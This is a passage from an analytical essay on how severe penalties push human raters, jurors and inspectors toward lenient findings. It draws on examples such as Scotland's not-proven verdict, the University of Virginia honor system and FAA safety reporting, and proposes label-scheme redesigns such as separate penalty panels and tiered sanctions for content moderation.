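A manager can suspect that a penalty is too high if recorded breaches fall after an increase but the number of breaches in the reference judgements does not. However, lowering the penalty would give some people who break the rule a lighter one than they deserve.

### Keeping raters unaware of the penalty

Raters cannot react to a penalty they don't know about. A company can hide the penalty by putting cases with different consequences into one queue, giving the categories neutral codes and using the same form for all of them. Raters then judge each case against a written threshold.

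The evidence for this is indirect. Raters who know nothing about the penalty may also assume a severe one, as Teitcher's mock jurors did, so it is better to tell them something true and general, such as "Another team decides what happens next, and the outcome may be no action at all."

Hiding the penalty from raters has drawbacks. Many annotators want to know what their labels are for, and raters who don't know the penalty can't warn anyone that it is unfair, so the company would have to ask other people whether it is fair. The penalty also can't be hidden from inspectors who have watched a colleague lose a job over the same rule.

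To check whether raters have learned which penalty each category carries, a manager can list the categories and the penalties and ask raters to match them. Someone guessing at random will get one right on average, however many pairs there are. If raters average five out of six, the company should stop relying on them not knowing the penalties.

### Separating the finding from the penalty

The jurors in the Macallister case misstated the value of a banknote because they had no other sure way to spare the defendant's life. A rater has less reason to soften a finding if somebody else can reduce or waive the penalty afterwards. This lowers C_TP in the threshold formula, because a recorded breach no longer guarantees the full penalty.

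Early in the seventeenth century, Scottish courts almost completely separated finding facts from deciding guilt. According to *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* (2024), jurors declared only whether particular facts were "proven" or "not proven", and the judge then declared the accused guilty or innocent. A juror who knew which facts would lead to a death sentence could still be lenient, but only by misstating a specific fact.

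Whoever sets the penalty needs to have a real choice, and raters need to know that. The students in Kaplan and Krupa's study convicted least often when an authority controlled a severe penalty, so a company could make raters more lenient by letting someone known for strictness set the penalty.

The penalty panel should be able to reduce the penalty to nothing but not to change the finding. If the panel can change findings, it will soften them as raters would have, and the record will be just as inaccurate. American nursing home officials did this fairly well when they set fines far below the maximum and left the finding of harm on file.

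A second decision takes time, and different panels may treat similar cases differently. The arrangement has failed if the panel imposes the maximum penalty almost every time, or if raters start asking what penalty it plans to impose before they record a finding.

### Recording features as well as the verdict

The form should ask factual questions, such as whether a picture shows a weapon, as well as for a verdict and the rater's estimate of how likely a breach is. A rater can write "no breach" for many honest reasons, but it is harder to write that there is no weapon when one is plainly visible.

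GAO's review of nursing homes with a history of harm is the best evidence for this. Inspectors graded actual harm too low even though they had described it in writing, but their descriptions let GAO detect the low grades afterwards.

The features cannot replace the verdict, because the models that Balagopalan and colleagues trained only on factual labels flagged too many items. Keeping both answers also lets the company check whether the penalty affects verdicts. Suppose reviewers tick every feature of a threat in 200 posts that could lead to a suspension and in 200 that could lead to a ban. If they call 170 of the first group threats but only 120 of the second, the penalty is a likely reason for the difference.

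The check fails if reviewers choose the verdict first and then tick whichever features support it. They may be doing this if the features they tick always match the verdict, especially in doubtful cases. It is more likely with long forms, so three or four questions directly about the rule are better than twenty.

### Replacing a single penalty with several

The University of Virginia's student-run honor system used to expel everyone it found guilty of lying, cheating or stealing. Students replaced expulsion with a two-semester suspension in 2022, and in July 2023 the university adopted a range of penalties from ethics seminars to expulsion. According to The Cavalier Daily's *Three semesters later* (2024), professors had hesitated to report minor cheating when every guilty verdict led to suspension or expulsion.

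Reports have since increased. Virginia Magazine's *Honor Up Close* (2022) calculated an average of 49 cases a year between autumn 2017 and spring 2022. The Cavalier Daily's *Honor Committee releases case summaries from end of Fall 2025* (2026) counts 101 reports in the 2025–26 academic year, and the chair of the student committee told the paper that reports had risen in each committee term since the reform. The size of the increase is uncertain because one of the article's subheadings seems to attribute about 100 reports to just five months.

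The penalties are only one possible cause. The committee also expanded its outreach, and students gained access to AI chatbots that make cheating easier. Some reasons for not reporting have little to do with the penalty. Students reported only 18% of cases between 2012 and 2017, and one student told Virginia Magazine that anyone who reports a classmate risks becoming "a pariah".

The increase was also in reports rather than verdicts. The Cavalier Daily's *Honor Committee reports two guilty verdicts for last semester* (2023) describes only three hearings in the first months of the new system, which found two students guilty and two not guilty. Four verdicts are too few to show whether student jurors had become more willing to convict.

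Before the reform, accounting professor Roger Martin reported 37 students whose online exams showed matching wrong answers. He left out other highly suspicious cases because he wanted to be certain. Thirty-three of the 37 promptly confessed, which suggests that his threshold was high. Virginia Magazine does not say that the penalty was why he wanted to be certain, and a professor who expects a long dispute might be just as cautious when the penalty is mild.

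The new system has one hearing to decide guilt and a separate panel of five committee members to choose the penalty. The panels had no precedents at first, so the committee began collecting summaries of similar cases. It also noticed a "severity gap", with few penalties available between seminars and suspension. A panel that thinks a seminar too weak and a suspension too harsh faces a smaller version of the original problem.

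Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, shows that the best penalty can jump at some level of harm, rather than rise evenly, once the expense of careful trials and the damage from false convictions are taken into account. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991), in *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, show that the best fine for a second offence can depend on what people gain from the offence. Of their four cases, a higher fine than for the first offence may be best in one, a lower fine in another, and the same fine in the other two.

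### When a middle category attracts cases

A scheme can offer several penalties for one finding, as Virginia does, or several findings with a fixed penalty for each. The second is riskier because a rater can reduce the penalty by choosing a milder category. People may choose a middle category even when it carries the same penalty as another, as experiments with Scotland's verdicts show.

Until recently, Scottish jurors could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven". The last two were both acquittals with the same legal effect. *The effect of verdict system on juror decisions* combined 10 mock trials in which 1,778 jurors judged the same evidence with either two verdicts or three. The share of jurors who convicted was 39.2% with two verdicts and 28.7% with three. The third verdict multiplied the odds of conviction by an estimated 0.59 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.76), after allowing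 for differences between the trials.

The middle verdict also reduced the odds of a "not guilty" verdict by 88%. Some jurors may have used it as a compromise. But the wording could matter more than the number of choices. In one of the experiments, another group chose only between "proven" and "not proven" and convicted about as rarely as jurors with all three verdicts. The word "proven" may have made people think harder about gaps in the evidence.

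These were individual verdicts given before any discussion, and a jury might decide differently. The experiments also did not vary the penalty, so they measure how a label affects people's choices rather than how a severe penalty does. They still give designers of labelling schemes reason to worry about a category marked "borderline" or "minor". If the next category up carries a severe penalty, raters who want to avoid that penalty have an even stronger reason to choose the milder category.

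The Scottish Parliament's *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* abolished the middle verdict, "not proven", for new trials from 1 January 2026. In the Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict*, the justice secretary argued that people misunderstood the verdict and that it could stigmatise the accused and leave complainers without closure. In *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition*, the Law Society of Scotland expressed significant concerns about the effect on trials.

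Comparing conviction rates before and after the change will not isolate the effect of the middle verdict, because the Act also raised the majority needed to convict from eight of 15 jurors to ten. Suppose each juror independently has a 50% chance of voting guilty. Under the old rule, the jury convicts half the time. If abolishing the middle verdict raises each juror's chance of voting guilty to 60%, the jury convicts only about 40% of the time under the new rule. Real jurors influence each other, but the example shows that convictions could fall even if every juror became more willing to convict.

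A company that needs severity grades can define them by features of the incident, such as its cost, and let a panel choose the penalty within each grade. The company should look closely at any grade that receives more cases when the penalty for the next grade up increases.

### Test cases and blind second reviews

A rater who records a breach may face an appeal, but usually no one notices when a rater misses one. State agencies that inspected nursing homes made this worse by reviewing the gravest findings more often than the mild ones. A company can correct this by mixing cases with known answers into the ordinary queue and by having a second person review a random sample of findings, including mild ones. Missed breaches then come to light as often as false accusations, which gives raters a reason to take them seriously.

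Repeat measurements were also part of the reform that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful. The second reviewer should see neither the first finding nor the penalty. An AI judge could do some of these reviews cheaply if the company has tested how stated consequences affect its judgments.

With test cases, a company can detect a change in a team sooner than a change in one person. By the sample-size formula used earlier, it needs about 77 known breaches before a new penalty and 77 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share raters catch from 62% to 40%. A reviewer who sees one known breach a day would need 15 weeks before the penalty and 15 weeks after. A team of 20, each seeing one a day, would need about four days before and four after, or somewhat longer because each person's mistakes tend to be alike. The queue also needs known innocent cases, or raters could score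 perfectly by reporting everything.

A low score on the test cases is also a finding about an employee. If it leads straight to dismissal, supervisors may start excusing mistakes, just as inspectors excused falsified logs. Feedback and retraining are safer first responses. Managers should also compare the test scores with the second reviews, because raters who do much better on the test cases have probably learned to recognise them.

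### Trading immunity for candour

None of these measures helps if nobody reports a case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) faces this problem because it needs pilots to describe mistakes that it can punish them for. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, describes what happened when the FAA changed the terms for reporting.

From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a reporting scheme for near collisions. It withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year. Reports then "fell dramatically", and the scheme produced too little information to continue. The FAA started a broader programme in 1975, but pilots' organisations distrusted the agency and mostly opposed the programme. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Reports rose about tenfold, and NASA received some 16,000 in under three years.

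Immunity probably helped, but it cannot explain the whole increase. The FAA seems to have offered a waiver already in 1975, and the new arrangement also won the support of pilots' organisations and added an intermediary that pilots trusted. A company that promises not to punish people who confess may get few confessions if the managers who could punish them read the reports.

The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, thought the bargain had gone too far. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another", he said in 1979. In 1976 and 1977, the agency completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to drop another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have broken a rule.

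Bond's critics blamed the FAA for much of this. Congressman John Burton found that in 28% of the blocked cases, the agency had failed to ask NASA within 45 days whether a report existed. Burton wanted to preserve the programme, so he had reason to minimise the damage. But even if Bond's figures overstate the problem, some pilots escaped penalties that the FAA would otherwise have imposed.

Before the 1979 compromise, one person's report stopped the investigation and protected everyone involved. The compromise let the FAA finish investigating and record a violation, but not fine or suspend a pilot who had filed a report. Each person now had to file a separate report to gain this protection.

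The current rules, in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), waive the penalty only for inadvertent violations. The pilot must report within 10 days and have no recorded violation from the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or evidence of incompetence. NASA removes names from ordinary reports, and the FAA may not use those reports for enforcement. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it on with the name attached.

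These exclusions answer most of the accountability objection, because they deny protection to people who break rules deliberately or repeatedly. A careless pilot may still escape a penalty once. Inspectors also still have some temptation to be lenient, since a recorded violation makes a pilot ineligible for the waiver for the next five years even if it brings no penalty now.

A student at Virginia who confesses before anyone reports or suspects the offence can use the confession as a complete defence. This may encourage more people to come forward, but a scheme that needs an accurate count of offences should at least keep an anonymous record of what they confessed.

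Managers should not use the number of voluntary reports to measure how often mistakes happen, because it also rises with trust. A fall in reports is a bad sign if radar or other observers detect as many incidents as before. It is also a bad sign if people report only mistakes that someone else saw, since they are then reporting to protect themselves.

Raters also need some protection. Nursing home inspectors and school principals avoided serious findings partly because those findings created more work for them. A company can give that work to another team, and it can prevent the people affected by a finding from choosing or threatening the person who makes it.

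### Redesigning a policy with only one penalty

In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, decided its first case about a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted a journalist's face under a bullseye. The Board upheld the ban but criticised Meta for having nothing between its ordinary strike system and a permanent ban for extreme violations, and for giving reviewers very broad criteria.

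Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained through employees she knew, and in a first internal review it removed a different post. The Board thought vague guidance might explain the missed threats. It found no evidence that reviewers held back because a ban seemed too harsh, so the case shows a gap in the penalties rather than leniency by reviewers.

Suppose a platform permanently bans anyone who posts a threat of violence and has no other penalty. Of every 1,000 posts it reviews, 200 are real threats. Its reviewers dread banning people, so they treat a wrongful ban as ten times as bad as a missed threat, as in the worked example, and label 42 posts as threats, two of them wrongly. The platform bans all 42 users, leaves 160 threats online, and trains its filter on the reviewers' labels.

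The redesign starts with a list of what the findings are for: removing posts, protecting targets, punishing users, counting threats and training the filter. The platform then replaces the single question "Should we ban this user?" with a short form:

- Does the post identify a real person?
- Does it show or describe serious violence against that person?
- Does it encourage anyone to carry out the violence?
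- Is it a quotation, a news report or an obvious joke?
- How likely is it that the post breaks the written rule against threats?

Reviewers see the post and the conversation around it, but not the user's earlier strikes or number of followers, which would hint at the penalty. The same queue includes posts being reviewed under other rules. A separate panel sees the user's history and chooses the penalty. The panel can decide on no penalty, but it can't change the reviewer's answers.

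If the reviewers give honest probabilities, the platform can require more certainty for harsher actions. Suppose that half of the posts above the highest threshold are grave, meaning that they identify a person and encourage others to attack. The same 1,000 posts would then lead to these results:

| Action | Certainty needed | Real threats | Innocent posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 50% | 76 | 764 |
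| Remove the post | 50% | 43 | 26 |
| Remove it and suspend posting for 30 days | 75% | 61 | 9 |
| Permanent ban | 91%, and a grave threat | 20 | 1 |

The platform now removes 124 real threats instead of 40, which greatly improves the record, and it bans half as many people. If a removal counts as 1 unit of penalty, a suspension as 10 and a ban as 30, someone who posts a threat can expect a penalty of 6.3 units, compared with 6.0 under the old policy, so deterrence has hardly changed.

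The redesign also harms more innocent people. It removes 36 posts that broke no rule, instead of two, and suspends nine users who did nothing wrong. Ross would probably object to punishing someone the reviewer thinks is only 75% likely to be guilty. The platform could raise that threshold, or it could remove the post in doubtful cases without suspending the user, which protects the target without blaming the user. Either way, users need a notice that names the rule and an appeal to someone who has not seen the first finding. The Oversight Board also recommends letting users explain their appeal in writing.

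Reviewers need a separate way to report urgent danger. A reviewer who thinks there is a 30% chance that someone will attack a journalist should alert a safety team immediately, whatever the platform later decides about the account.

The platform can lengthen suspensions for repeated minor threats, but it should publish one set of limits. The Oversight Board found that one of Meta's pages listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes, while another page listed it after ten. The platform should also check for users who stay one strike short of a ban.

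Before launch, the platform sends a few hundred old posts through the queue, with reference judgements from people who know nothing about the penalties. It repeats this after launch and introduces the policy in some countries before others, to separate the reviewers' reaction from a change in users' behaviour. The redesign has failed if reviewers' probabilities bunch just below 91%, or if they stop ticking the features that make a threat grave.

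Recorded threats should rise from 42 to 160 per 1,000 reviewed posts even if users behave as before. The platform should warn its managers and regulators of this before the first new figures appear. Otherwise they may conclude that the milder penalties caused more threats, and bring back the automatic ban.
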